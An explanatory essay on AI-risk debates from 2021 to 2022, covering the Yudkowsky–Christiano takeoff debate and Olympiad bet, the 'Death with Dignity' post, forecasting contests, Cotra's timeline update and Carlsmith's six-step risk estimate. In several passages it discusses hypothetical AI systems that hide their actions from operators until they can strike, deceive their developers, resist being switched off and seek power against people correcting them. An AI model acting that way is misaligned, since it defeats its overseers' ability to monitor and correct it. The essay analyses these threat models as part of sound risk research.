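On 14 September, Yudkowsky went through Christiano's essay passage by passage before the two debated it live. In the log, which MIRI published on 22 November, Yudkowsky said he expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until everyone suddenly died. He agreed that every technology has precursors. For example, an hour before physicists in Chicago ran the first self-sustaining nuclear reaction, they had a pile of uranium and graphite that almost sustained one. But he denied that a precursor with 95% of the technology has anything close to 95% of the effect, and gave three reasons.

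Yudkowsky argued that performance can jump when the underlying ideas change only a little. AlphaGo added few new ideas to existing AI, yet it broke the trend in how well computers played Go. He also argued that the world contains thresholds. An AI that can hide only 95% of what it is doing will wait, because its operators would catch it, but it will strike once it can hide everything. The economy has thresholds too. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day saves almost no time overall if approval and production take as long as before. In his talks with Ngo, he gave more than even odds to scenarios in which AI becomes able to destroy the world before anyone is allowed to sell self-driving cars on the mass market. Finally, he argued that an AI might improve its own design, and that humanity has no experience with a technology that does that.

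Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed most directly about what the difference between humans and chimpanzees implies for AI progress. Human brains differ only modestly from chimpanzee brains, yet people build nuclear plants and chimpanzees do nothing a tenth as impressive. Christiano argued that evolution had not selected chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas AI developers will aim at usefulness all along, so it should rise more smoothly. Yudkowsky thought this explained too little. He argued that evolution changes a brain by adding a small number of genes, so human evolution shows that small changes to a design can produce very broad ability. In his view, developers might find such a change before their narrower products had spread through the economy.

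Yudkowsky's examples refute the claim that precursors must have proportionate effects, but they don't show that a jump is likely. He said he was offering possible counterexamples rather than predictions. Christiano expected continuous progress in crowded and economically important fields because many well-funded groups are looking for every improvement. That expectation is reasonable for most technologies, but neither man could show whether general intelligence resembles them.

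Cotra joined the argument in two later sessions, which covered early prototypes and whether progress comes mainly from computing power or from better designs. She had also forecast when transformative AI would arrive, using a method called "biological anchors" that compares the computation needed to train AI with quantities from biology. Yudkowsky argued in a fictional dialogue that people learn nothing useful from such forecasts. Holden Karnofsky, Cotra's colleague at Open Philanthropy, replied that her report gave a soft upper limit on the time remaining, not a best guess.

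A slow takeoff lowers someone's catastrophe estimate only if they expect people to make use of the warning it gives. Yudkowsky didn't expect that, so he could have conceded the whole dispute about takeoff and remained almost as pessimistic. He pointed to the Covid pandemic, in which the rich countries had vaccinated their own people and then failed to build many more vaccine factories. He thought that even if an AI company noticed its system concealing things and stopped, it wouldn't know how to align the system, and another company would go ahead.

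### The Olympiad bet

Christiano wanted predictions on which the two views differed and which they could check before the end of the world, but these were hard to find. Yudkowsky named several developments that he thought more likely under Christiano's view than under his own, including ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year and a $10 trillion training run for a single AI model. Christiano expected neither before the danger from AI became critical. In the comments on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, he offered a 25% chance of four consecutive years of economic growth above 10% before 2045, driven by automation. He saw that this was a poor bet, since Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world was about to end.

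Christiano and Yudkowsky settled on a bet about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest in which school students solve six hard problems over two days. Christiano set out the terms in early 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022). He gave an 8% chance that an AI would be able to win gold at any of the four contests from 2022 to 2025, and a 4% chance that it would solve the hardest problem. Yudkowsky had said at least 16%, and Christiano used 16% when Yudkowsky didn't name a higher figure.

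Christiano also wrote down in advance how a gold would change his forecasts. He might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, and his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%. A gold won without solving the hardest problem would change his estimates somewhat less, and a silver or bronze would not change them at all.

In July 2024 an AI reached silver-medal standard on International Math Olympiad problems. On 19 July 2025, OpenAI's Alexander Wei announced that an experimental language model had performed at gold level. Wei said the model worked under the contestants' time limits, without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language (quoted in Willison, 2025, *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*). Google also had a gold-level result that month.

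The terms of the bet caused some confusion. In a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano explained that he had meant an AI built before the contest, while Yudkowsky had said the ability would exist by the end of 2025. A commenter on the post about the bet later reported that the market had settled as "yes" and that Christiano had confirmed the outcome.

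#### How much the result should change anyone's mind

A result favours one view over another in proportion to how much more probable that view made it. Yudkowsky had given an AI gold a probability of 16% and Christiano 8%, so the likelihood ratio was 2 in Yudkowsky's favour. Doubling the odds corresponds to one bit of evidence, which is how Christiano scored the bet. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 92/84, or about 1.1, in Christiano's favour, which is roughly an eighth of a bit. Yudkowsky stood to gain much more from a gold than he would have lost without one because both men thought a gold unlikely.

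The ratio of 2 applies in full only if the two forecasts express the two views of takeoff. Christiano doubted that they did. Both men had spent little time on the question, and he called the bet mostly a test of his intuition about a field in which he had never worked. One commenter would have multiplied the odds by only about 1.05. The choice makes a large difference:

| Probability given to Yudkowsky's view before the result | After a gold, with a ratio of 2 | After a gold, with a ratio of 1.05 |
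|---|---|---|
| 20% | 33% | 21% |
| 50% | 67% | 51% |
| 80% | 89% | 81% |

Christiano planned a slightly larger change than the first ratio allows. Moving from 30% to 50% multiplies the odds of a hard takeoff by 7/3, or about 2.3. Combined with his overall 8% probability of a gold, this implies that he thought a gold was about 13% likely if a hard takeoff was coming and 6% likely if it wasn't.

A smaller change of view seems right for other people. Many of those who expected a gold did not particularly believe in sudden takeoff. One commenter put the chance at 30%, purely on a hunch that the problem would be easier than most people thought, and another believed most people in deep learning would put it above 16%. The result is evidence that AI improved at mathematics faster than Christiano had expected, but someone who predicted fast and continuous progress would have expected it too.

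AI also progressed toward the gold-medal result in visible stages. By April 2024, an AI system could solve 27 of 30 Olympiad geometry problems on a standard test, and the silver-medal result came three months later. This looks more like the continuous progress Christiano expected than like a jump, although Yudkowsky had always allowed that precursors would exist. Christiano had also warned that theorem proving attracted little investment, so a surprise there would be weak evidence about fields that attracted more. The gold-medal result does even less to settle Yudkowsky's dispute with Ngo, since Yudkowsky had accepted from the first session that AI might become superb at proofs without being dangerous.

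### Who changed their mind

The recorded changes of mind during the debates were small. Ngo withdrew an early claim about how naturally minds follow rules, calling it far too general, and said he now had a much better outline of what Yudkowsky meant by consequentialism. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who was following the sessions, learned from Ngo's point about how little knowledge genes can carry. Christiano initially put the chance of Olympiad success by the end of 2025 below 4%, then raised it to 8% for a gold medal after looking at past problems and medal thresholds.

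In the log of his discussion with Christiano, Yudkowsky recorded how new evidence changed his assessment of Christiano's view, though none of these changes concerned the probability of catastrophe. On 19 October he noted "an iota of evidence" for Christiano's side. Two weeks later he cited EfficientZero, which had reportedly learned to play Atari games from only 100,000 frames, and said that the result, if true, falsified Christiano's view as applied to the most AGI-like part of current research.

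Christiano may have moved further since. In 2026 a LessWrong commenter wrote that Christiano had said in conversation a few days earlier that he now gave a slow takeoff, by his own definition, only a 40% chance. If this secondhand report is accurate, he has gone beyond the even odds he had planned to adopt after a gold medal. The comparison may be inexact, because his 30% in 2022 was for a "hard takeoff", which he may not have meant as the exact opposite of a slow one.

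## The "Death with Dignity" post of April 2022

On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky announced on LessWrong that MIRI had adopted a new strategy called "Death with Dignity". He wrote that humanity would not solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard to, and that people should help humanity "die with slightly more dignity". Readers left more than 500 comments, and many could not tell how much of the post he meant.

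### The estimate

Yudkowsky started with the research that might have justified some hope. He wrote that MIRI had not solved alignment but at least knew that it hadn't. He thought Christiano's plans had no chance of working in practice before DeepMind destroyed the world. Chris Olah was studying "transparency", which means examining a neural network's internal numbers to work out what it is doing. Yudkowsky expected that this work, at its current rate of progress, would at best produce a speculative warning that a system at DeepMind might be planning to deceive its operators. Managers would ask what they could do, nobody would know, and the managers would carry on because the warning was uncertain and competitors were close behind.

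As in the September chat, he thought that caution at the leading companies would only delay catastrophe. If DeepMind and Anthropic both held back, he expected Facebook's AI laboratory to destroy the world about a year later. By April 2024, MIRI's leaders had become relatively more hopeful about restraint imposed by governments, in the form of international agreements to halt frontier AI development for a very long time (MIRI, 2024).

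Yudkowsky put humanity's chance of survival so low that doubling it would only take it "from 0% to 0%". He recalled that he had worked hardest when the chance seemed to be around 50%, had partly burned himself out, and was now trying a little less hard. He didn't date either figure or name an event that had changed his mind. Rob Bensinger, his colleague at MIRI, guessed that Yudkowsky and Soares had gone over several years from "really quite gloomy" to "even gloomier", so some of the decline in his estimate may have come well before 2021.

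Bensinger described in more detail how Soares's estimate had risen and then fallen. In 2014, according to a newspaper's paraphrase, Soares saw only a 5% chance that people would program sufficient safeguards into advanced AI. After a conference in Puerto Rico, where the cooperative mood and some of the key people impressed him, he gave humanity a double-digit chance of success. He lowered it again when the political situation worsened and when he decided those people understood the problem less well than he had thought.

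Yudkowsky asserted his estimate in the post more than he argued for it. He told a story about managers ignoring a warning and compared alignment to rocketry and computer security, where things go wrong in ways nobody foresaw. He left the technical reasons for a list he published two months later, so readers in April 2022 had to take the number largely on trust. One commenter, who had read a private draft of that list, valued it far above the post, which they called a rant. Another asked Yudkowsky to split his estimate into three parts: when AGI would arrive, whether researchers would have a promising alignment method by then, and whether governments could get everyone to use it. The commenter wanted to know which part accounted for most of his pessimism, since a person who expects AGI within ten years should do different work from one who expects thousands of researchers to fail at alignment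 over fifteen. Bensinger replied that he didn't know Yudkowsky's answer, but guessed that the difficulty of alignment mattered more than the dates.

### How far it was a joke

At the end of the post, an imaginary questioner points out the date and asks whether it is all an April Fool's joke. Yudkowsky answers "Why, of course!" and calls the post a preview of what he might need to say later if matters became that desperate. In a clarification that Yudkowsky and Soares endorsed, Bensinger wrote that only that answer and the title were meant as jokes. He described "death with dignity" as a way of thinking about one's work and did not see how it could be an organisation's strategy or policy. He said the 0% figure was loose language of a kind Yudkowsky often used, and that the rest of the post stated Yudkowsky's views.

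Jeffrey Ladish (2022), in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, reached the same conclusion because he had heard Yudkowsky say nearly everything in the post on days other than April Fools' Day. In the September 2021 chat, Yudkowsky had already said that preparing for a miracle would probably look like "trying to die with more dignity".

Bensinger also said that the people with the most weight in MIRI's research decisions did think humanity's chance of success was very low, and would continue to act on that belief. But MIRI had not given up on reducing the risk, did not require its researchers to share the estimate or the attitude, and would become more optimistic if the situation improved. Not everyone on its research staff put the chance of success below 5%. In Bensinger's May 2021 survey, the five MIRI respondents had put the probability of losing most of the future's value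 to misaligned AI at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%, so three of them left at least a 30% chance of avoiding that loss. Bensinger didn't think the range of views had changed much since.

The joke also caused trouble because Yudkowsky had devoted much of the post to honesty. One commenter said she would count the final answer as a lie if he really believed things were so desperate. He replied that a lie is meant to deceive, and that a false statement everybody knows to be false is not a lie. She asked what everybody was supposed to know. Her question was fair, since other readers were still asking whether this was MIRI's policy. Bensinger had objected to the title before publication, and he came to think the line about a preview was a mistake because it sounded plausible.

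### Dignity as log odds

Yudkowsky defined dignity as humanity's log odds of survival. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Taking the logarithm to base 2 gives a score in bits:

log odds = log₂(p / (1 − p))

A 50% chance scores 0 bits. Each doubling of the odds adds one bit wherever it starts, but the same bit buys very different amounts of probability:

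| Chance of survival | Odds | Log odds | Chance after one more bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 | 66.7% |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | −3.2 | 18.2% |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | −6.6 | 2.0% |
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | −10.0 | 0.2% |

A project that doubles the odds of success when the chance is 1% adds only one percentage point, which can seem too little to bother with. But seven such doublings would raise the chance from 1% to 56%. The last would add 17 percentage points, but only because of the six before it. A person who scores work in bits gives all seven equal credit, so they have a reason to do the first even when success looks remote. Yudkowsky accepted that enough such contributions could in principle save everyone, but told readers not to get their hopes up.

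The scale also lets people with different estimates agree on how much a piece of work helps. One commenter imagined two people trying to open a combination lock in the dark, one of whom thinks it has three dials and the other ten. They disagree about how close they are to opening it, but agree that learning the first digit is worth 3.3 bits. Christiano, who rejected most of the post's factual claims, liked the measure partly for this reason.

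However, another commenter showed that log odds make a poor final goal. Suppose people think their chance of survival is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1%. Their overall chance is 0.55%, which is better than a flat 0.5%. But their average log odds are −8.3 bits, compared with −7.6 for the flat 0.5%, so someone who maximised average log odds would choose the lower chance of survival. They might even refuse to find out which of the two chances was the true one. Yudkowsky answered by comparing the problem to gambling. A gambler who expects many more opportunities to bet should stake a fraction of their money each time, rather than risk it all on a 51% chance of doubling it. Yudkowsky would judge success in the long run by plain probability, and meant log odds as a guide for choosing the next piece of work while the chance was still very low.

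The argument for continuing also depends on what "0%" stands for. No number of doublings would raise a chance of exactly zero. Bensinger said he would be shocked if Yudkowsky's figure were as low as one in a billion (about −30 bits). One in 100,000 (about −17 bits) was far below his own estimate, but he could believe that Yudkowsky held it. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, wrote that with Yudkowsky's apparent estimate she might have given up on alignment research, because she would not sacrifice a large part of her present life for an astronomically small gain. Bensinger agreed that people should give up if the chance were small enough, but he thought even one in a hundred was far above that point.

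### Long shots and comforting lies

Yudkowsky anticipated that some people would respond to a tiny chance of survival by arguing that, if everyone dies unless a particular clever scheme works, they may as well act as if it will work. He thought that people who argue this way rarely stop at one such assumption. When they meet another unpleasant fact, they assume that away too, and they don't keep count. Someone who makes three independent assumptions, each with a 20% chance of being true, is planning for a world that has only a 0.8% chance of being real.

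He also thought that such schemes usually do harm. Their inventors dismiss objections by saying that everyone is doomed otherwise, and the schemes take money and people that more realistic efforts need. He still placed what hope he had in being ready for a miracle, as in the September chat, but he expected few pleasant surprises. He wrote that when engineers misunderstand rocketry, the rocket explodes earlier than they feared rather than flying further on less fuel. Bensinger's examples of being ready included building a team that excels at machine-learning experiments, so that it already exists if someone finds a promising method.

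A researcher can still work on something improbable without fooling themselves. Ladish expected any successful plan to need several things to go right. He thought it reasonable to pick one of them and start work, even if the others would probably fail. Yudkowsky was criticising people who also believe that the others will go right.

Yudkowsky supported his distrust of schemes with a severe rule of thumb that a plan that seems to have a 40% chance of working in a complicated and untested field has no chance in practice. Even a plan that seemed certain to him would have perhaps a 50% chance. He cited no record of past projects to justify such a large discount. Engineers in difficult fields eventually succeed, usually after failures they can learn from, so the rule depends heavily on his belief that nobody can fully test an AGI in advance.

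Yudkowsky rejected lying for similar reasons. His questioner suggested keeping the public calm with false optimism, so that people who knew the truth would keep their funding and nobody would panic. Yudkowsky replied that if good people lie, others can no longer learn anything from what they say. If a real opportunity appeared, those people would have to persuade everyone they had deceived to act on it together, and nobody would have a reason to believe them. He would not commit drastic and unethical acts either, because they would not save the world. But he thought that some people who try to reason from consequences overlook the indirect ones, such as the loss of trust when someone robs a bank to help the poor. He advised them to rely on their ordinary sense of right and wrong instead. He added that he had tried for years to avoid alarming people, and it hadn't helped.

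### The number and the attitude

Many objections did not dispute the estimate. In the most prominent critical comment, a user called AI_WAIFU rejected the slogan with an expletive and said that this held "regardless of the odds of success". The commenter argued that aiming for a dignified death was emotionally the same as giving up, and that people with that goal would not fight as hard. If humanity did survive, AI_WAIFU did not want to look back on having aimed for anything less than survival.

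Ladish argued the same side in more detail. He accepted the goal of raising the log odds and, for the sake of argument, the claim that humanity was probably doomed, but he objected to the word "dying". When he searched for "dying with dignity", the first results were about terminally ill patients ending their lives, and he thought the phrase suggested accepting the inevitable. He proposed "playing to your outs", an expression from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who knows they are badly behind identifies which future cards could still win the game, however unlikely, and keeps preparing for those until the game is over.

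His commenters thought the comparison was risky, because a card player can list the outs and nobody can do that for AI. A person might pursue the one route they had thought of and ruin others they had never noticed. One reader pictured a hundred people doing this independently and often working against each other. Another pointed out that inventing a plan that does great damage is much easier than inventing one that solves alignment, so a few people with bad plans would be enough to outweigh the benefit. Ladish replied that people drawn to destructive plans tend to carry them out badly. He was more worried that too few people were trying to make good plans.

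One reader in the same discussion defended the original slogan, arguing that when every plan seems to leave survival at 0%, people can still sense which of two plans is more dignified and choose on that basis. Whether this works is a psychological question, and the answer probably differs from person to person. Ladish was very confident only that Yudkowsky's phrase was bad for Ladish himself.

Kosoy disagreed with Yudkowsky about the probability of success. She thought researchers were making considerable progress towards a theory of how deep learning works and would more likely than not have a good one within a decade. She also expected transformative AI to take longer than he did, because she thought it needed qualities that existing systems lacked. One commenter who put the chance of success at about 30% upvoted the post anyway, reasoning that people should share what they believe. According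 to one of Yudkowsky's colleagues, most people who worked full-time on alignment thought catastrophe far less likely than he did.

### Morale and reputation

The post distressed some readers. One said it had brought them to tears, and another knew three people who had each lost most of a day or more trying to stop thinking about it. Ladish had just spoken to a leading alignment researcher whose motivation had suffered from Yudkowsky's repeated message that every plan would fail, though Ladish didn't know how common this was.

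A computer science student at MIT reported that the post had persuaded two out of three friends not to work on AI or alignment. The student reasoned that trying was hopeless if Yudkowsky was right, so their only hope was that he was wrong and the problem was easy or not real. Another commenter pointed out that the student was adopting a convenient belief because the alternative was too bleak, a habit Yudkowsky had warned against. The commenter added that Yudkowsky could be badly overconfident without the problem being easy.

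Other people started working on alignment because of the post. One reader concluded from it and a technical report by Christiano's organisation that nobody knew what to do, and set aside four days to think about alignment. Another decided to stop leaving the problem to the experts. Someone later guessed that most of the people who entered the field in the year after the post did so mainly because of it. Ryan Greenblatt, an alignment researcher, thought that quite unlikely. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wouldn't say "most" either, but he had heard newcomers cite this post more often than any other. These accounts don't show whether the field gained or lost people overall, because nobody counted those who left or stayed away, and Habryka was less likely to hear from them.

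Several commenters worried about how the post would look to outsiders. One had a brother who refused to engage with arguments about AI risk because he saw Yudkowsky as an alarmist with a cult-like following. Another replied that far fewer people would have been convinced of the danger without Yudkowsky. Some wanted the community to hire public relations staff, while others thought this was incompatible with saying what one believes. Yudkowsky's argument against lying doesn't settle that dispute, because a person can refuse to deceive anyone and still decide not to publish a near-zero estimate of humanity's chance of survival, without the supporting argument, on April Fool's Day.

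## Surprising AI results and other outside evidence, 2021 to 2022

Yudkowsky named no event that had lowered his estimate, and much of MIRI's pessimism came from the failure of its own research. Other people pointed to events that anyone could check. They cited AI's progress in mathematics, which was several times faster than paid forecasters had expected, and governments' recent handling of the pandemic.

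### Steinhardt's forecasting contest

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt's machine-learning research group at the University of California, Berkeley, launched a contest to forecast progress on four benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare AI systems. Forecasters on the platform Hypermind predicted the best score any system would have reached by 30 June in each year from 2022 to 2025. They gave a range of probabilities as well as a single best guess.

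One of the four was MATH, a set of school mathematics competition problems that Steinhardt's group had released earlier that year. The group had found that accuracy rose very slowly as models got larger, and thought substantial progress would take new algorithms. At least one person told them the dataset was pointless because it was so far beyond what AI could do. *Import AI 240* (2021), a March issue of Jack Clark's AI newsletter, was headed "The unbeatable MATH benchmark". In August, the best system scored 6.9%, and Steinhardt thought most people would score below 50% on it.

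The forecasters expected the best MATH score to reach 12.7% in 2022, 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. Steinhardt was surprised that they expected so much. He wrote that August that the 2025 figure had changed his mind considerably, and that he now expected more AI progress over the next four years than he had before. Even so, the forecast for 2022 was far too low:

| Benchmark | Forecast for 30 June 2022 | Best score |
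|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in videos) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (recognising images altered to fool the system) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH score rose by 43 percentage points instead of the forecast 6, and nearly reached the forecast for 2025 three years early. Steinhardt (2022), in *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?*, called this "much faster than predicted". The results for MATH and MMLU both fell outside the ranges that the forecasters had given a 90% probability. If the four forecasts had been independent and the ranges well judged, the chance of two or more misses would have been only about 5%. The best MATH score had reached 94.8% by the start of 2025, when Metaculus' public forecasting question *What will be the best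 accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021) closed.

The contest had weaknesses. The average participant stood to win only about $80 per benchmark, and the software limited how wide a range they could enter. But Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast, without that limit, from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record. Samotsvety gave AI only about a one in four chance of scoring above 50.3% by 2026.

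A more serious doubt is whether the miss reflects a general tendency to underestimate AI. One reader of Steinhardt's results pointed out that researchers had tried very few systems on MATH when the forecasters made their predictions. Scores on a new benchmark can leap once people start working on it. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting missing words, the best score went from 7.3% to 49% within a year. The forecasters should therefore have allowed for a leap, even if they thought it unlikely. Another commenter cited an earlier analysis of AI forecasts on Metaculus, which had found weak evidence that people expected more progress than occurred. A year later, in *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt judged that the experts had done fairly well in the second year. The contest is good evidence that forecasters had been overconfident about two tests, but it doesn't establish that they always underestimate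 AI.

The results still changed some people's beliefs. One LessWrong reader wrote that Steinhardt's account had made them more worried about AI risk than any other post on the site that year, though perhaps for no good reason. A forecaster moved their median date for human-level AI from after 2050 to about 2050, partly because of MATH. Both were reacting mainly to the speed of progress.

Only adversarial CIFAR-10 had much to do with safety. It measures whether a system still recognises images that have been changed slightly to fool it. Steinhardt found it somewhat worrying that progress here was slower than expected while abilities advanced quickly. However, this is very weak evidence about how hard alignment is, because the shortfall was under four percentage points on a single test of image recognition, and a system can be hard to fool and still pursue the wrong goal.

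### The models of March to June 2022

The contest's two largest surprises came from new DeepMind and Google language models. In March, DeepMind's Chinchilla showed that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text they used. A smaller model trained on more text did better with the same amount of computing. Chinchilla also set the MMLU score in the table. In April, Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), was much better than earlier models at problems that take several steps of reasoning. OpenAI's DALL-E 2, also from April, produced far more realistic images from written descriptions than its predecessor had.

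In May, DeepMind's Gato used a single network to play Atari games, caption pictures, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm. On 30 June, the day the contest's forecasts came due, Google published Minerva, a version of PaLM further trained on scientific papers and mathematical web pages. Minerva produced the contest's MATH result. Later systems have far surpassed all five models.

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, suggested that in April 2022 Metaculus forecasters had brought forward their predicted date for AGI because of Chinchilla, PaLM and DALL-E 2. *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (2022) drew attention to the drop. In the comments, Greg Colbourn noted that the predicted date had been 2032 in August 2020 and had risen as high as 2047 by October 2021, so part of the fall reversed an earlier rise. Ryan Carey warned that the question only required one system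 to do four tasks that AI could already almost do, which would not be enough to automate all human work.

The timing also raises doubts about Alexander's explanation. In a later discussion, *Metaculus predicts weak AGI in 2 years and AGI in 10*, a commenter placed the turning point in December 2021, before any of the new models appeared. The commenter couldn't think of an event that month to explain it.

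Gato's effect on one forecaster shows how much the wording of a question can matter. The forecaster had doubted that anyone would bother to combine language tasks and game playing in a single system. After DeepMind did so, they moved their date from 2034 to 2026. Much of that eight-year change came from learning what developers would choose to build, so it is weaker evidence of when AI will be able to do most human work.

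Some people saw little reason in the new models to revise their views. One commenter argued that the previous two years had gone much as staff at the leading AI companies expected, including those who thought AGI would arrive in the second half of the 2020s. The commenter added that some people who thought AGI was about thirty years away had also expected this progress. If both groups expected the same results, the results do not help much in deciding which group is right.

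### Cotra's revision

In her 2020 *Draft report on AI timelines*, Ajeya Cotra estimated about a 15% chance that transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to the industrial revolution's, would arrive by 2036, and a 50% chance by about 2050. On 2 August 2022, in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, she moved the 15% date to 2030 and the 50% date to 2040, and raised the chance by 2036 to 35%. She listed seven reasons for expecting AI sooner, roughly in order of importance, and surprisingly fast progress on benchmarks came sixth. The most important was that she no longer thought transformative AI would need to do almost everything a remote worker can do. Automating most AI research would be enough, she now thought, because the resulting systems would soon automate the rest of science. She also decided that the first such systems wouldn't need to learn new skills as efficiently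 as people do. Deep learning had not "hit a wall" since 2020, which modestly raised her confidence, and she corrected an error that had made computing power look almost ten times too expensive. In the other direction, she was surprised by how few valuable uses companies had found for language models. Her model still badly underestimated algorithmic progress, which a later review, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, put at about 200% a year instead of the 30% she had assumed.

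Chinchilla unexpectedly implied a later date for transformative AI under Cotra's forecasting method. Her method starts with a model about as large as the human brain and then calculates how much data it would take to train it. Chinchilla implied that a model of a given size needs more data than she had thought, which would make transformative AI more expensive and therefore later. A commenter objected that developers could still train models the old way, so discovering a cheaper way could only bring AI closer. Another explained that both could be right, because the date moves later if the model's size is held fixed but earlier if its performance is. The objection is persuasive to anyone who doesn't believe that transformative AI has to be as large as a brain.

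Cotra also described social pressures on her estimate. For two years, people had constantly told her that her dates were too late and almost never that they were too early, although she thought most economists and machine-learning researchers would have said the opposite. She described a temptation to change her forecast too little, because a large revision would make the old one look unreasonable. Her revision is therefore not fully independent of other people in her circle changing their minds.

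Cotra's figure for 2036 more than doubled, which by itself would more than double an estimate of the chance of catastrophe by that year. But her reasons for raising it also gave her some hope about alignment. If fairly limited AI could automate research, people might use it to make very fast progress on alignment in the months before anyone built a system able to take over the world. She was not sure how realistic this was.

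### What the pandemic showed about institutions

Christiano wrote in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (June 2022) that he would not necessarily expect humanity to "rise to the challenge" of a new problem with very high stakes. He had been "50-50 about this in 2019", and COVID had lowered his confidence further. He thought there was a good chance that the world's response to AI would be totally unproductive even if everyone agreed on the danger.

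Christiano didn't give a new figure. If his confidence in a good response had fallen to a hypothetical 40%, the chance of a poor response would have risen from 50% to 60%. That would make catastrophe a fifth more likely in scenarios where only a good response could prevent it, but it might make little difference if alignment turns out to be easy.

Early in the pandemic, contributors to the Alignment Forum had compared it to a slow takeoff. They argued that in both cases people would have earlier experience to learn from, warning signs, and time to agree that there was a problem. Yet many governments had failed to apply the lessons of SARS, an earlier coronavirus outbreak, and had then wasted a month in early 2020 when they could have stocked up on protective equipment and tests. As late as March, some articles dismissed the virus as no worse than flu.

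One critic agreed that institutions had probably failed on a large scale in the pandemic but did not expect the same failure with AI. The critic argued that many of the pandemic's problems were new, and that a slow takeoff would give people longer to see problems coming. Another participant asked why anyone would expect fewer new problems from AI, which has no precedent. The critic's point about time is stronger, because the virus spread around the world within weeks, while a slow takeoff by Christiano's definition includes at least four years of extraordinary growth.

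Readers of Cotra's update disagreed about what the pandemic showed. One thought governments will take unprecedented action when a threat is big enough, since they had put more than half the world's population under some form of stay-at-home order. This reader added that governments could restrict AI more easily than people's movements, because advanced chips come from a few factories that cost billions of dollars. Another replied that the response had faded quickly and become a political fight, and that people tend to play down each new AI ability instead of taking it as a warning. The first reader answered that the response had faded in every country except China, so politics was probably not the main reason it faded.

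They were partly arguing about different things. The first reader claimed only that heavy-handed regulation could delay AI, and was pessimistic about its quality. Governments that act forcefully but badly could make AGI arrive later without making it safer. So the lockdowns are evidence about when AGI will arrive, and the failures of preparation are evidence about whether people would use the extra time well.

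In October 2022, Nate Soares argued in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* that smaller disasters would do little to improve policy. When a reader asked whether anyone was building public support for pandemic preparedness, another named the Pandemic Prevention Network, then found a notice on its website that its operations were on hold. One dormant charity is weak evidence, but the answer was discouraging less than three years after the pandemic began.

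### Competition between laboratories

Christiano also agreed with Yudkowsky that competition would make it hard to hold AI back. He called "Don't build powerful AI systems" a difficult policy to carry out because it would need a kind of international coordination that has often failed, even when the stakes were clear and countries had less to gain by cheating. He based this on the history of such agreements, not on anything AI labs did in 2021 or 2022.

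He thought commercial pressure would not correct the problem either, because companies can probably make valuable products without solving alignment, so their customers will not force them to solve it before it is too late. In his view, this makes the problem vastly harder institutionally but not much harder scientifically, since researchers can still learn from experiments if they have the time and money. Someone could therefore become more pessimistic about competition without becoming more pessimistic about alignment research.

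The reader who had cited the lockdowns was less worried about a race to build AGI. Competitors have a reason to hurry if they believe that whoever builds AGI first will take over the world, but nuclear weapons once seemed to offer a similar prize. The philosopher Bertrand Russell said that only a world government could stop countries from developing and using them, and the reader thought events had proved him wrong. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because several countries did build nuclear weapons and have only refrained from using them since 1945. Yudkowsky expected an AGI to be deadly as soon as someone ran it at a dangerous scale, so restraint after building one might come too late.

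In mid-2022, competition had not yet pushed every company to release its best models. One commenter on Cotra's post thought she had seen few commercial language models because large companies such as Google feared a scandal if a model caused harm. Another predicted that the first hugely popular application would be the final test of whether the market preferred capability to safety, and a point of no return. Cotra replied that people could still do plenty after that, including alignment research. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than four months after her post.

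## Joseph Carlsmith's move from 5 percent to over 10 percent

In May 2022, Joseph Carlsmith raised his estimate of the probability of catastrophe from about 5% to more than 10%, three months before his colleague Cotra changed the date by which she expected transformative AI. He had calculated the 5% figure by multiplying the probabilities of six steps. He didn't say which probabilities he had changed, but readers can narrow down the possibilities from the numbers he had already published.

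### Six steps to catastrophe

Carlsmith wrote about a type of AI he called an APS system (for "advanced, planning, strategically aware"). It outperforms the best people at some tasks that bring power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. It makes and carries out plans to pursue objectives, using a model of the world. That model predicts, about as well as a person could, what the system could do with more computing power or what would happen if it stopped people from switching it off. AlphaGo makes plans, but it doesn't qualify because its model covers only the Go board. A language model that writes a business plan on request doesn't qualify either, unless it writes the plan to further some objective of its own.

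APS is a lower bar than AGI, because an APS system does not have to be good at most intellectual work. Carlsmith warned that some systems that meet this bar might not be very threatening.

Carlsmith concentrated on AI systems that seek power because he thought people could usually contain other failures. In a talk at Harvard in March 2022, he compared those other failures to a plane crash or a nuclear meltdown. A crashed plane stays where it fell, and radioactive contamination doesn't resist cleanup. An AI seeking power would work against the people trying to correct it, and might plan better than they did.

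The six steps all have to happen by 2070, a date Carlsmith chose because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether he was right. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have already happened, so he could multiply them:

| Step | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
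| 3. Building ones that don't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some of those in use seek power and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
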